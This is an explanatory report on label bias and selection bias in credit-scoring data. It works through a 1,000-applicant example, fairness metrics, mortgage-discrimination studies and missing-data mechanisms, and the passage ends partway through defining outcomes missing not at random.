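# Label bias and selection bias in lending data, and pre-processing methods that try to correct them

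## What do lending data record, and what are label bias and selection bias?

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Lenders use the scores to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and at what price. They build the models from records of earlier lending, which have two well-known faults. Some of the recorded outcomes are wrong or came about unfairly, which researchers call label bias. Lenders also know the outcomes of only some people, who may differ from future applicants, which is called selection bias. Since around 2010, computer scientists have developed methods for correcting the records before training a model on them. Banks have their own techniques for guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid.

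### How a lender trains a credit model

Every past case in the training data has features and a label. The features are facts the lender had when the person applied, such as income, existing debt and time in the current job. The label is the outcome the model should learn to predict. As early as 1941, Durand published a formula that scored applicants on such features. It gave points for each year of age between 20 and 50, for safe occupations, for owning a bank account or a house, and for being a woman, according to *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

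Logistic regression, still the usual benchmark, works in much the same way. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability of default:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

A z of −1.5, for example, gives a default risk of about 18%. Training chooses the coefficients that make the predicted probabilities fit the labels of past cases as closely as possible. Newer methods such as neural networks and gradient boosting (a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but they fit the same labels. If the labels are wrong, a more flexible model will reproduce their errors more closely.

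FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, describes how card issuers build credit-scoring models. The modeller normally gathers at least 1,000 "good" accounts, 1,000 "bad" ones and about 750 rejected applicants, then narrows a list of perhaps hundreds of characteristics to the few that best separate good accounts from bad. Each answer on the application earns points, and the total is the applicant's score. The bank then chooses a cut-off and gives credit to applicants who score at or above it. A lower cut-off brings in more customers and more losses, so choosing it is a business decision rather than a statistical one. Some banks also have a person review applicants with middling scores.

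### Who drops out before there is a repayment record

A lender has a full record to learn from only after a person applies, gets approved, takes the loan and either repays or defaults. Some people drop out at each step.

Some people never apply for loans, so no lender's file contains them. Tanzi (2025), in *Americans see growing risk they’ll get turned down for loans*, reported that 8.5% of US consumers were "discouraged borrowers" in early 2025, meaning that they did not seek loans because they expected a refusal. That figure comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, and EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* puts it at 8% that October. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026), 33% of adults had applied for any kind of credit during the year, the lowest share since this measure began in 2015. Richardson (2026), in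 *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, argues that mortgage applicants increasingly tend to be people who already have money, because buyers who can see that they cannot afford the payments stay away.

Lenders then turn some applicants away. In the Federal Reserve survey, a third of applicants were refused or got less credit than they had asked for. The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) put the overall rejection rate at 16.1% for the twelve months to June 2026, down from 23.1% a year earlier. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the Federal Reserve's figure includes people who got a smaller loan than they wanted. But the seven-point fall in the New York Fed's rate suggests that two models trained a year apart could learn from rather different parts of the applicant pool.

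An approved application does not always become a loan. US mortgage data record the outcome of each application, and the FFIEC (2026), the council of federal bank regulators, published them for 4,782 institutions. Richardson divides the 13.5 million applications of 2025 into loans made, denials and "fallout", which covers applicants who withdrew, never completed the paperwork, or were approved but did not take the loan. Those who were approved but did not take the loan have a favourable decision on file but will never have a repayment history with that lender.

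Finally, a loan's outcome is unknown until the loan is repaid or defaults. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on the risks of lending to people whose outcomes no one has seen, uses the 2012 public files of LendingClub, a US online lender, and keeps only loans that had ended in full repayment or default. Of the 390,644 applications, 337,277 were rejected. The other 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those defaulted. So fewer than 14% of these applications have a known outcome. The features are also not recorded in quite the same way for both groups. A rejected application shows the amount the person requested, while the amount on an issued loan may already include a reduction by the credit department.

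### Approval labels and repayment labels

This process produces two kinds of label. An approval label records whether the lender granted the loan. A repayment label records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, and it exists only for loans the lender made.

Researchers often treat records of lenders' decisions and records of borrowers' repayment as interchangeable "credit data". *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) lists the public datasets in common use. The label in one of them, with 690 applicants, is "Approved". In another, with 30,000 credit card clients, it is default on a payment, and others use "good credit" or "bad credit". A model trained on approvals learns to predict lenders' decisions, while one trained on defaults learns to predict whether borrowers will repay. If the lenders' decisions were bad, a model can reproduce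 them very accurately, and nobody could tell from its accuracy that they were bad.

An approval label can therefore correctly record what the lender did and still be a poor guide to who would have repaid. Repayment labels are less certain than *Getting Fairness Right* (2020) suggests when it places them among the "indisputable facts", next to thermometer readings, and limits its concern about human bias to labels that record human decisions. For one thing, somebody has to define default. According to the FDIC chapter, banks define a bad account differently; for lending to low-risk customers, the definition commonly includes any account 90 days or more overdue. Somebody who paid in full after a four-month gap may count as bad at one bank and good at another.

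A deeper objection is that repayment itself may be a skewed measure of creditworthiness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives two readings of a dataset in which men repay more often than women. The gap may reflect a real difference in creditworthiness caused by structural discrimination. Or women may be just as creditworthy, and men repay more often because they face easier conditions. On the second reading, the measure is skewed, and in the paper's simulations accuracy on the true outcome falls steadily as the skew grows, because the model cannot detect it. The repayment records look the same on either reading, so a lender would need outside evidence to choose between them.

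### Plain definitions of the two biases

Label bias means that the recorded labels depart from those a correct and even-handed process would have recorded, and do so in a way that differs systematically between groups rather than at random. Suppose a loan officer regularly approves men and refuses women with the same income, debts and payment history. The women's files then carry unfavourable labels that a fair officer would not have given them, and a model trained on many such files will learn to give lower scores to women, or to people whose other features resemble women's.

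Selection bias means that the people in the training data differ systematically from the people the model will score, even if every label is correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, describes the standard case, in which a scorecard trained only on approved applicants covers just the part of the population that earlier underwriters found acceptable. To check for this problem, the study ran the finished scorecard on 264 rejected applicants. None came out as low-risk, and the study concluded that the rejections had been sound. But the rejected applicants had no repayment records, and the scorecard had been trained only on approved applicants. The result shows that the scorecard's ratings match the earlier underwriters' decisions, which would be expected whether or not those decisions were right.

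*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this "selection bias from prior decisions". It is also called "selective labels", meaning that earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. How much harm it does depends on why the outcomes are missing, especially on whether the recorded features account for the lender's choices.

### An example with 1,000 applicants

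Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from a group that lenders have favoured in the past and 500 from a group they have disfavoured. In each group, 400 people would repay a loan and 100 would default. The lender approves 300 people in the favoured group, of whom 255 repay, and 150 in the disfavoured group, of whom 135 repay. For simplicity, everyone approved takes the loan.

| | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
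|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay if given a loan | 400 | 400 |
| Approved | 300 | 150 |
| Approved and repaid | 255 | 135 |
| Approved and defaulted | 45 | 15 |
| Rejected | 200 | 350 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 145 | 265 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 55 | 85 |

A real lender would know the applications, approvals, rejections and repayments in this table, but not the second row or the last two. Those rows also assume that there is a fact about what a rejected person would have done. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that one could instead hold that no outcome exists without the loan. The example takes the first view, as most of the literature does, because otherwise "the correct label" for a rejected applicant would have no meaning.

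The approval rates are 300/500 = 60% and 150/500 = 30%. The usual measures of unequal treatment start from these.

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups in the share that receives the favourable label or prediction, here 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. It can be calculated without repayment data. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses this gap to measure discrimination in both a dataset and a model's predictions.

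The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them, which gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference (*Bias in Machine Learning Software*, 2021). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) mentions a proposal to treat ratios of 0.8 or less as disparate impact, based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature. The example's ratio of 0.5 is well below that threshold.

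The base rate is the share of a group that has the favourable label, so it depends on which label is used. For approval labels, the base rate is 0.60 in the favoured group and 0.30 in the disfavoured group. For repayment labels, the rates are 255/300 = 0.85 and 135/150 = 0.90. Among all 1,000 applicants, the share who would repay is 0.80 in both groups. A model fitted to approval labels will rate the disfavoured group as half as deserving of a loan. A model fitted to repayment labels may rate that group as slightly more likely to repay than the favoured group, and may overestimate how likely both groups are to repay.

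Equal opportunity is a condition from Hardt and colleagues. Among people who truly merit the favourable label, the model should accept the same share of each group:

P(accepted | would repay, favoured) = P(accepted | would repay, disfavoured)

The lender's past decisions fail it, because the lender accepted 255 of the 400 good applicants in the favoured group (63.75%) but 135 of 400 in the disfavoured group (33.75%). However, the lender does not know how many good applicants each group contained. If it calculates the same shares from its repayment records, which cover only approved applicants, it finds that it approved all 255 recorded repayers in one group and all 135 in the other, or 100% for both. A new model would not automatically score 100% on these records, but testing it on them could still be misleading. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research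 in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can conflict. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also object that it rules out a perfect model whenever the groups' true repayment rates differ. If only 300 people in the disfavoured group would repay, a lender that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would approve 80% of one group and 60% of the other. It would meet equal opportunity but miss demographic parity by 0.20. The original example assumes that the true rates are equal, so a perfect lender would satisfy both. Whether to assume this about a real population is one of the main disputes in the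 field.

The table shows both biases. If the approval label is supposed to mark people who would repay, it is wrong for the good applicants who were refused, 145 in the favoured group and 265 in the disfavoured group, and for the 45 and 15 people who got loans and defaulted. The label bias is the uneven distribution of these errors between the groups. The selection bias is in the repayment labels, which contain no errors of this kind but cover only the 450 of 1,000 applicants who got loans. The favoured group makes up two thirds of those 450 but only half of all applicants. Of the 450, 87% repaid, while 80% of all applicants would have.

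### How other authors use the terms

The vocabulary is not settled, and the differences are large enough to mislead someone who moves from one paper to the next.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) defines label bias as any measurement error in the outcome, such as when a record of rearrest stands in for actual reoffending. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) uses a narrower, causal definition, in which the protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination) affects the label in a way that the truth does not warrant. The paper pairs this with "sample bias". *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) is narrower still, modelling "labeling bias" as a process that flips favourable labels to unfavourable ones, with a fixed probability, in one group only.

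*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) departs furthest from ordinary usage by calling a labelling rule biased if it violates the chosen fairness constraint. Under demographic parity, the repayment labels of the 450 borrowers above would count as biased because the two groups' repayment rates, 0.85 and 0.90, differ, even though every label is true. This definition is convenient for building algorithms because one can check it without knowing whether the labels are true, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish false labels from true ones that violate the constraint.

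Other papers categorize these biases differently. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) uses "label bias" for several problems, including biased judgement by human labellers and a gap between the thing of interest and the proxy recorded for it. These two problems often occur together. An approval label is an example of both, because a person made the decision and approval is not the same as creditworthiness. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes measurement bias and historical bias, which enters the data from the world even when the sampling is perfect.

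*Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) treats selection bias as one cause of a wider problem, "representation bias", in which the data contain too few cases of some group for a model to work well on it. This can happen to a small minority even in a perfectly drawn sample. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the definitions above. It describes label bias as a process that changes the labels and leaves the rest of each record alone, and selection bias as a process that decides which records stay in the data, and it gives a formal model of each.

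### Three places to make a correction

A lender that wants to counter these biases can change the data (pre-processing), the model's training (in-processing) or the decisions (post-processing). Shahbazi and colleagues use these standard names in their survey of the options.

Pre-processing changes the data before the lender trains a model. The lender might give more weight to approved applicants from the disfavoured group, relabel some of the 265 people it seems to have refused wrongly, or alter the features. In-processing changes the training procedure. The algorithm still fits the labels, but with an added penalty or constraint on predictions that treat the groups too differently. Post-processing changes only the model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues, for example, take a finished score and set a separate cut-off for each group so that the lender accepts the same share of the people who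 repay in each group.

Pre-processing appeals to lenders mostly for practical reasons. Kamiran and Calders write that normal tools can be used once the data are corrected. A bank could train a logistic regression on the corrected file this year and a gradient boosting model next year without redesigning the correction, whereas a constraint inside the training procedure has to suit the particular algorithm. Their main methods also use the protected attribute only during training. Separate cut-offs for each group require the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision and to hold the groups to different scores, which is legally far more delicate. Kamiran and Calders found that discrimination often remains even after the attribute is deleted from the data, because other features carry much of the same information.

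Pre-processing needs access to the training data. A lender that buys a finished score from a credit bureau, whose formula is largely confidential according to the FDIC chapter, can adjust little besides its own cut-off. A balanced dataset also does not guarantee a balanced model. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on discrimination-free data is likely to discriminate less, and they test this on unmodified data. That is the proper way to test it, but they acknowledge that if a biased process produced the labels, accuracy against those labels is a debatable goal.

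Banks are used to altering their training data. The roughly 750 rejected applicants in the FDIC chapter's typical sample have no repayment labels, so the modeller infers which of them would have been good accounts and which bad, and adds them to the file. This step, called reject inference, is meant to make the model more accurate across the full range of applicants, not to make it fairer between groups.

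## How do past decisions and loan terms bias the labels?

Approvals are convenient to learn from because every applicant the lender decides on gets an approval label, including those it refuses. For this reason, *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) models mortgage approvals rather than loan performance. Such a model could automate underwriters' work or give a regulator a baseline for spotting unusual decisions. But training on approvals treats every underwriting decision as correct.

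### How a biased decision becomes a correct answer

Let y be the recorded decision (1 for approval, 0 for denial) and y_fair the decision an unbiased lender would have made on the same application. In Tenev's notation, discrimination means that y < y_fair for some members of a group. The training file contains y but not y_fair, so if the model approves a creditworthy person whom a loan officer refused, training counts the approval as an error and adjusts the model to avoid it.

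Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, show the effect of a single label in an invented file of seven past loan decisions. Every white applicant with a high income got a loan, but one Black applicant with a high income was refused. They trained a model on the file and tested it on 700 pairs of made-up applicants who differed only in race. The model treated the two applicants differently in 181 pairs, but in only one pair after they deleted that refusal and retrained it. No single decision would matter this much in a real file, which has far more than seven records, but a consistent pattern of refusals could.

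Deleting race from the data may not stop a model from learning bias in past lending decisions. Tenev tested the equivalent for ethnicity on 2,067,993 real applications for US home-purchase mortgages in 2018. Lenders had denied 6.5% of them, and 7.2% of the applicants were Hispanic or Latino. Tenev added simulated bias against this group to the lenders' decisions, then trained a gradient boosting model on ordinary underwriting variables without ethnicity. The model still reproduced the added bias, presumably because features such as location or property type were correlated with ethnicity. Tenev notes that the result depends on the data and the model, since a rigid model may be unable to distinguish the groups.

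Sometimes loan officers themselves use neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. An officer who avoids a neighbourhood because of its residents' race will refuse its white residents too. Two applicants with the same recorded features, including address, then get the same decision whatever their race. A comparison that controls for neighbourhood would find no racial gap, although the decisions are biased.

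A recent US case involves both discretion and a proxy. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that until 2018 underwriters could override the company's model on approvals and prices, with no written policy on when to do so. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest allegedly designed a later model, in part or in whole, to replicate decisions made this way. Until September 2017, its refinancing model also used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the Attorney General says penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million, so no court has ruled on them.

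### How much discrimination remains in approvals

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) provides the most detailed recent evidence on US mortgages, based on confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Unlike earlier federal data, these records include the applicant's credit score, debt payments relative to income, and loan size relative to the property's value. They also include the recommendation of an automated underwriting system, which is software from the government-backed mortgage programmes and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood.

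| What the comparison controls for | Black–White gap in denial rates | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| The recommendation plus credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender, county, month and other features | 2 points | 1 point |

The remaining gap for Asian applicants was 1.4 points. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s, with similarly detailed data, found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the decline since then to better compliance with fair lending law.

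Bhutta and colleagues also doubt that discrimination explains all of the last two points. Even with the same controls, the automated systems recommended Black applicants 1.5 points less often than White applicants. The software isn't given applicants' race, so this difference must come from something outside the researchers' data, such as cash reserves, which lenders may also consider. To check, they measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants. Lenders that were stricter with White applicants also had larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants (a correlation of 0.63), and the most lenient lenders had gaps close to zero. Among lenders whose loan performance the researchers could track, the stricter ones had fewer delinquencies.

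This is good evidence that unrecorded risk explains part of the gap, but it doesn't show how much. An officer's bias probably matters most in borderline cases, and a strict lender may have more of those, which would produce the same correlation. The study also measures only unequal treatment of people with the same risk factors. Many lenders set tougher requirements than the automated systems. If some of those requirements disproportionately exclude minority applicants without predicting repayment, they also put wrong labels in the file, and the two-point figure would leave out most of those labels.

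An average gap can also hide wide variation in how officers use their discretion. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found an unexplained approval gap for Black applicants of 2.4 points at the start of the month and about zero at the end. Applications arrive evenly through the month, but about half of all mortgages close in its last week. The gap narrowed more, by 3 to 3.3 points, for officers who had made relatively few loans in previous months and so had more reason to worry about their jobs.

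Giacoletti and colleagues attribute the month-end pattern to loan officers' effort. In survey data, Black borrowers more often had to refile paperwork or correct errors in their credit records, and officers who need to close loans have a reason to help with that. This fits the reasons lenders gave in the data of Bhutta and colleagues, where "incomplete application" and verification problems account for many of the unexplained denials, especially of Asian and Hispanic applicants. The records give closing dates rather than approval dates, so some of the pattern may come from borrowers who prefer to close at the end of the month. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' preferences and finances explain less than half of it. Month-end loans to Black borrowers were also relatively less likely to default, which would be unlikely if officers were simply lowering their standards to meet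 a target. If the effort explanation is right, two applicants with the same features can get different labels because of the date.

### Why average default rates cannot prove a higher bar

Another way to look for discrimination is to see how approved loans turned out. If a lender demands more of one group, the people it barely approves from that group should be better borrowers than those it barely approves from other groups. Economists call this an outcome test, and the idea goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1950s.

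The average default rate of approved borrowers seems a natural measure, because any lender can calculate it. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, 15% of the favoured group's borrowers defaulted and 10% of the disfavoured group's. It looks as if the disfavoured group had to clear a higher bar. But a lender that applied the same bar to everyone could have produced every number in that example, if the applicants' risks were spread like this:

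| Default risk, judged from the application | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 people, 5 would default | 100 people, 5 would default |
| 20% | 200 people, 40 would default | 50 people, 10 would default |
| Above 20% | 200 people, 55 would default | 350 people, 85 would default |

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is 20% or less. It approves 300 people in the favoured group, of whom 45 (15%) default, and 150 in the other group, of whom 15 (10%) default. The favoured group's borrowers default more often only because a larger share of them are close to the cut-off.

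Average default rates can also hide a stricter cut-off for one group. If the lender refused anyone in the disfavoured group with a risk above 15%, and everyone it approved from that group had a risk of exactly 15%, both groups would default at the same rate. This is known as the infra-marginality problem. The average includes people well within the cut-off, but testing for a stricter cut-off requires comparing people right at it.

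Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, found a way to observe applicants near the cut-off. They studied 45,507 first-time applicants to a British lender that made small, short loans at very high interest. Its branches used a rotation system to assign each applicant to one of 254 examiners, effectively at random among those who could serve someone of that nationality. Some examiners were much more lenient than others. Suppose that, per hundred applicants, a lenient examiner makes ten more loans than a strict one and brings in £2,000 more profit. Since the two examiners see similar people, the ten extra borrowers, who are the marginal applicants, must have earned the lender £200 each on average.

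Marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more than marginal native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Marginal older applicants earned £347 more than younger ones, and there was no significant difference between women and men. So the examiners were refusing immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than others they approved. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of averages that the examiners set a higher standard for these groups, though it comes from one lender in an unusual market.

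Another way around the problem is to use loan prices. If a lender charges each borrower according to risk, safe and risky loans should earn about the same return, so average returns can be compared across groups. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, calculated returns on 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform, estimating borrowers' race and sex from their names and other data. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform wanted higher returns from riskier borrowers, which should have raised returns on loans to Black borrowers and men.

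Coots and colleagues conclude that Black borrowers and men got relatively favourable terms. They could not see the platform's risk scores, so they trained their own model on the same features, without race or sex. It underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and overestimated defaults by women. The finding concerns the pricing of loans the platform made, so it provides little evidence about whom the platform refused. It also depends on recorded defaults being a fair measure of risk, which some researchers dispute.

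### How the terms of a loan affect who defaults

Whether someone defaults depends partly on the loan. Two equally reliable people might each borrow $10,000 for three years, one at 10% interest and the other at 25%. Their monthly payments would be about $323 and $398. If both have their working hours cut and can then spare $350 a month, only the second will default. Their repayment labels differ because of the interest rate, and a model trained without it will attribute the difference to whatever else distinguishes the two borrowers.

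Lenders usually charge higher rates to people they consider riskier, so when they misjudge a borrower as risky, the higher rate can contribute to a default that makes the judgement seem correct. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) offers indirect evidence that past pricing affects how models handle default labels. It examines recorded defaults to which a model assigns such a low probability that an automated cleaning tool would discard them as errors. The share of such defaults differs between income brackets, and the paper traces this partly to loan amounts and the interest rates the lender had already set. However, it treats the defaults themselves as ground truth.

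A larger loan has the same effect as a higher rate, because it raises the monthly payment. Experimental evidence suggests that even a small extra payment can cause people to miss payments on other loans. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues randomly encouraged some consumers to take a "credit builder" loan, which is meant to improve credit scores. On average the loan had no effect on scores, and it caused people to fall behind on loans they already had. One lender's repayment labels can therefore depend on other lenders' loans to the same people.

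Servicing, the collection of payments and handling of arrears, can also bias the labels. A later due date or a payment plan may keep an account from reaching 90 days overdue, while a borrower with the same problem whose servicer offers neither may end up with a bad label. If one group gets less of this help, its labels will look worse. Bhutta and colleagues found signs that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service while arranging their mortgages, but this is not evidence about servicing after the loan is made.

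The definition of default can change which group looks risky. At the British lender, examiners' bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants who were just as profitable in the long run. Much of the long-run profit came from borrowers who topped up their loans or took out new ones, and repayment of the original loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. When Dobbie and colleagues repeated their test with early default as the outcome, the bias against immigrants and older applicants disappeared, because the examiners were following the incentives in their bonuses. A model trained on early defaults would probably reject the same profitable immigrants, even if every label were accurate.

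### Defaults that a credit score helps to cause

A credit score can affect repayment as well as predict it, because a lower score may lead to worse terms or a refusal when someone needs to refinance. This effect is hard to isolate because people with low scores also tend to be in worse financial shape. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, isolate it using a quirk in how scores treat credit inquiries.

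When someone applies for credit, the lender checks their credit report, and this inquiry can lower their credit score. To avoid penalizing people for shopping around, the scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. Someone whose second inquiry falls just outside the 14 days has two counted inquiries instead of one, but their credit report is otherwise comparable to that of someone whose second inquiry falls just inside. A jump in defaults at the cut-off should therefore be the effect of the score. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would fail if more careful borrowers knew the rule and timed their applications to stay within the 14 days.

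An additional counted inquiry lowered credit scores by five points on average. Default did not change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier derogatory marks, such as past delinquencies. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that in this second group, at least 13% of the difference in default between people with low scores and people with higher scores is self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes from the scores themselves.

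A scoring company's incentive to limit self-fulfilling defaults depends on how it judges its scores. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company aiming for accurate forecasts would want to limit them. The arithmetic for one borrower suggests why. If the forecast probability p is correct, its expected squared error is p(1 − p). Raising a borrower's risk from 20% to 23.2% increases that error from 0.160 to about 0.178, because the outcome is harder to predict. But a company that judges its scores by how well they separate defaulters from non-defaulters, as is common for credit models, has the opposite incentive. The extra defaults happen to people with low scores, which makes the scores look better at separating the two groups.

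A default on file can also reduce the income that someone needs to repay the next loan. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied a Swedish policy change that altered how long past defaults stayed publicly visible. People whose defaults disappeared sooner were more likely to have a job and earned more.

Neither result directly concerns race or sex, so they imply label bias between groups only if a disfavoured group has more people with damaged credit records. That seems likely for Black mortgage applicants, whose average credit score was over 40 points lower than White applicants' in the data of Bhutta and colleagues, but these estimates are not enough to calculate the size of the bias.

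### Is repayment still a better target than past approvals?

Repayment labels have the advantage of recording an outcome rather than the lender's judgment. An unpaid loan costs the lender money whatever the reason. Repayment can also show that a lender was wrong about a group, as in the British study, where a model trained on approvals would have treated the examiners' mistakes as correct. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a machine learning model trained on long-run profit would have eliminated the bias and earned about 61% more per applicant in marginal cases. Tenev adds that giving members of a disadvantaged group loans they cannot repay may not improve their welfare, so even a lender concerned mainly with fairness has reason to consider actual repayment.

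Most of this case still holds despite the evidence on self-fulfilling default. The 13% is a minimum, but it applies to people with derogatory marks, and there was no effect on people with clean records. The score may therefore have little influence on the label for many borrowers. Approval labels can't be defended in this way because they are the lender's own opinions.

But the British result depended on choosing long-run profit rather than early default as the outcome, so advice to "use outcomes" is incomplete unless it specifies which ones. A default at 25% interest is good evidence about how that person copes with a loan at that rate, but weaker evidence about how they would cope at 10%.

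A lender can reduce the problem by recording the terms of each loan and predicting default at the terms it plans to offer. That works only if similar people borrowed on different terms in the past. If the lender charged nearly everyone in one group the high rate, its records contain few examples of how people in that group repay at the low rate.

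## How do rejections and unequal access to credit distort the sample?

Recording the terms of each loan can't make up for the missing repayment records of applicants a lender refused. These applicants are usually riskier than the ones it accepted.

### What a lender learns from the people it accepts

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* traces the term "selective labels" to a 2017 study of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that person. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a new system is hard to evaluate because the data for doing so come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

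The simplest response is to ignore rejected applicants and to train and test the model as if accepted borrowers were the whole population. This is called the "known good-bad" approach (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021).

In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, this approach gives repayment rates of 85% and 90%, although the true rate is 80% in both groups. The error in each group depends on how many people the lender refused and how much worse they would have repaid than the people it accepted:

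recorded rate − true rate = share refused × (repayment rate of accepted − repayment rate of refused)

The repayment rate among accepted applicants exceeds the rate among all applicants by the rejection rate times the difference in repayment rates between accepted and rejected applicants. This is 40% × (85% − 72.5%) = 5 points for the favoured group and 70% × (90% − 75.7%) = 10 points for the disfavoured group, in which 265 of the 350 rejected applicants (75.7%) would have repaid.

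The lender's records don't show how many of the 350 refused applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the disfavoured group's true repayment rate is 27%, and if all would have, it is 97%. The range for the favoured group is narrower, 51% to 91%, because the lender refused a smaller share of that group's applicants.

Selection makes the disfavoured group look better in this example, but in other cases it could make the group look worse. If the lender had chosen its 150 borrowers from that group at random, about 80% would have repaid, and the favoured group, at 85%, would have looked safer.

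Real lenders may have even less information. In the 2012 LendingClub data, the company rejected 86% of applications, and 16% of the loans it made ended in default. The default rate across all applications could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 89%, if all of them would have. The extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about how many rejected applicants would have defaulted.

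The missing outcomes can also change which model looks best. *Hidden Tails* compared three models on these data by their average squared error in the worst 5% of cases. On the loans that LendingClub made, a logistic regression that gave defaults double weight in training did best, with an error of 0.66 against about 0.80 for the other two. Across all applicants, its estimated error was the highest, at 0.81, and gradient boosting had the lowest, at 0.73. Those estimates assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same recorded features. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the lender made its decisions.

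### Three reasons an outcome can be missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to credit. Let a = 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 if not, let X be the applicant's recorded features, and let y be whether the applicant would default. To see how these kinds differ, suppose 100 applicants have identical recorded features and 80 of them would repay.

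Outcomes are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of approval:

P(a | X, y) = P(a)

If a lender approves applicants at random, the repayment rate it records is right on average. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would repay. If the lender approves 50 of the 100 at random, about 40 will repay, which is the same 80% rate. Such trials are rare because the lender knowingly makes loans it expects to lose money on. Kozodoi and colleagues obtained a sample of randomly approved loans from a micro-lender, and they know of only one earlier group of researchers with similar data.

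Outcomes are missing at random if approval depends only on the recorded features:

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X)

Despite its name, this condition doesn't require approval to involve chance. A fully automated scorecard meets it because it treats all 100 people alike. If it approves them, the lender will correctly learn that 80% repay. The lender's borrowers will still be safer overall than its applicants, but a model that uses the features can learn the right repayment rate for each type of person the lender accepted. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, the condition can hold even if the lender has changed scorecards over the years, as long as it documented every change and knows exactly how it approved loans.

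A strict cut-off causes a different problem by excluding a whole range of applicants from the repayment data. LendingClub's minimum credit score in 2012 was 660, and *Hidden Tails* counts 180,903 applications below it, or 46% of the total, none of which led to a loan. A model can score these people only by extending a pattern from people with higher scores, and the lender has no repayment records to check whether that pattern continues below 660.

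Outcomes are missing not at random if approval also depends on the outcome itself, through facts that the lender did not record:

P(a | X, y) ≠ P(a | X)

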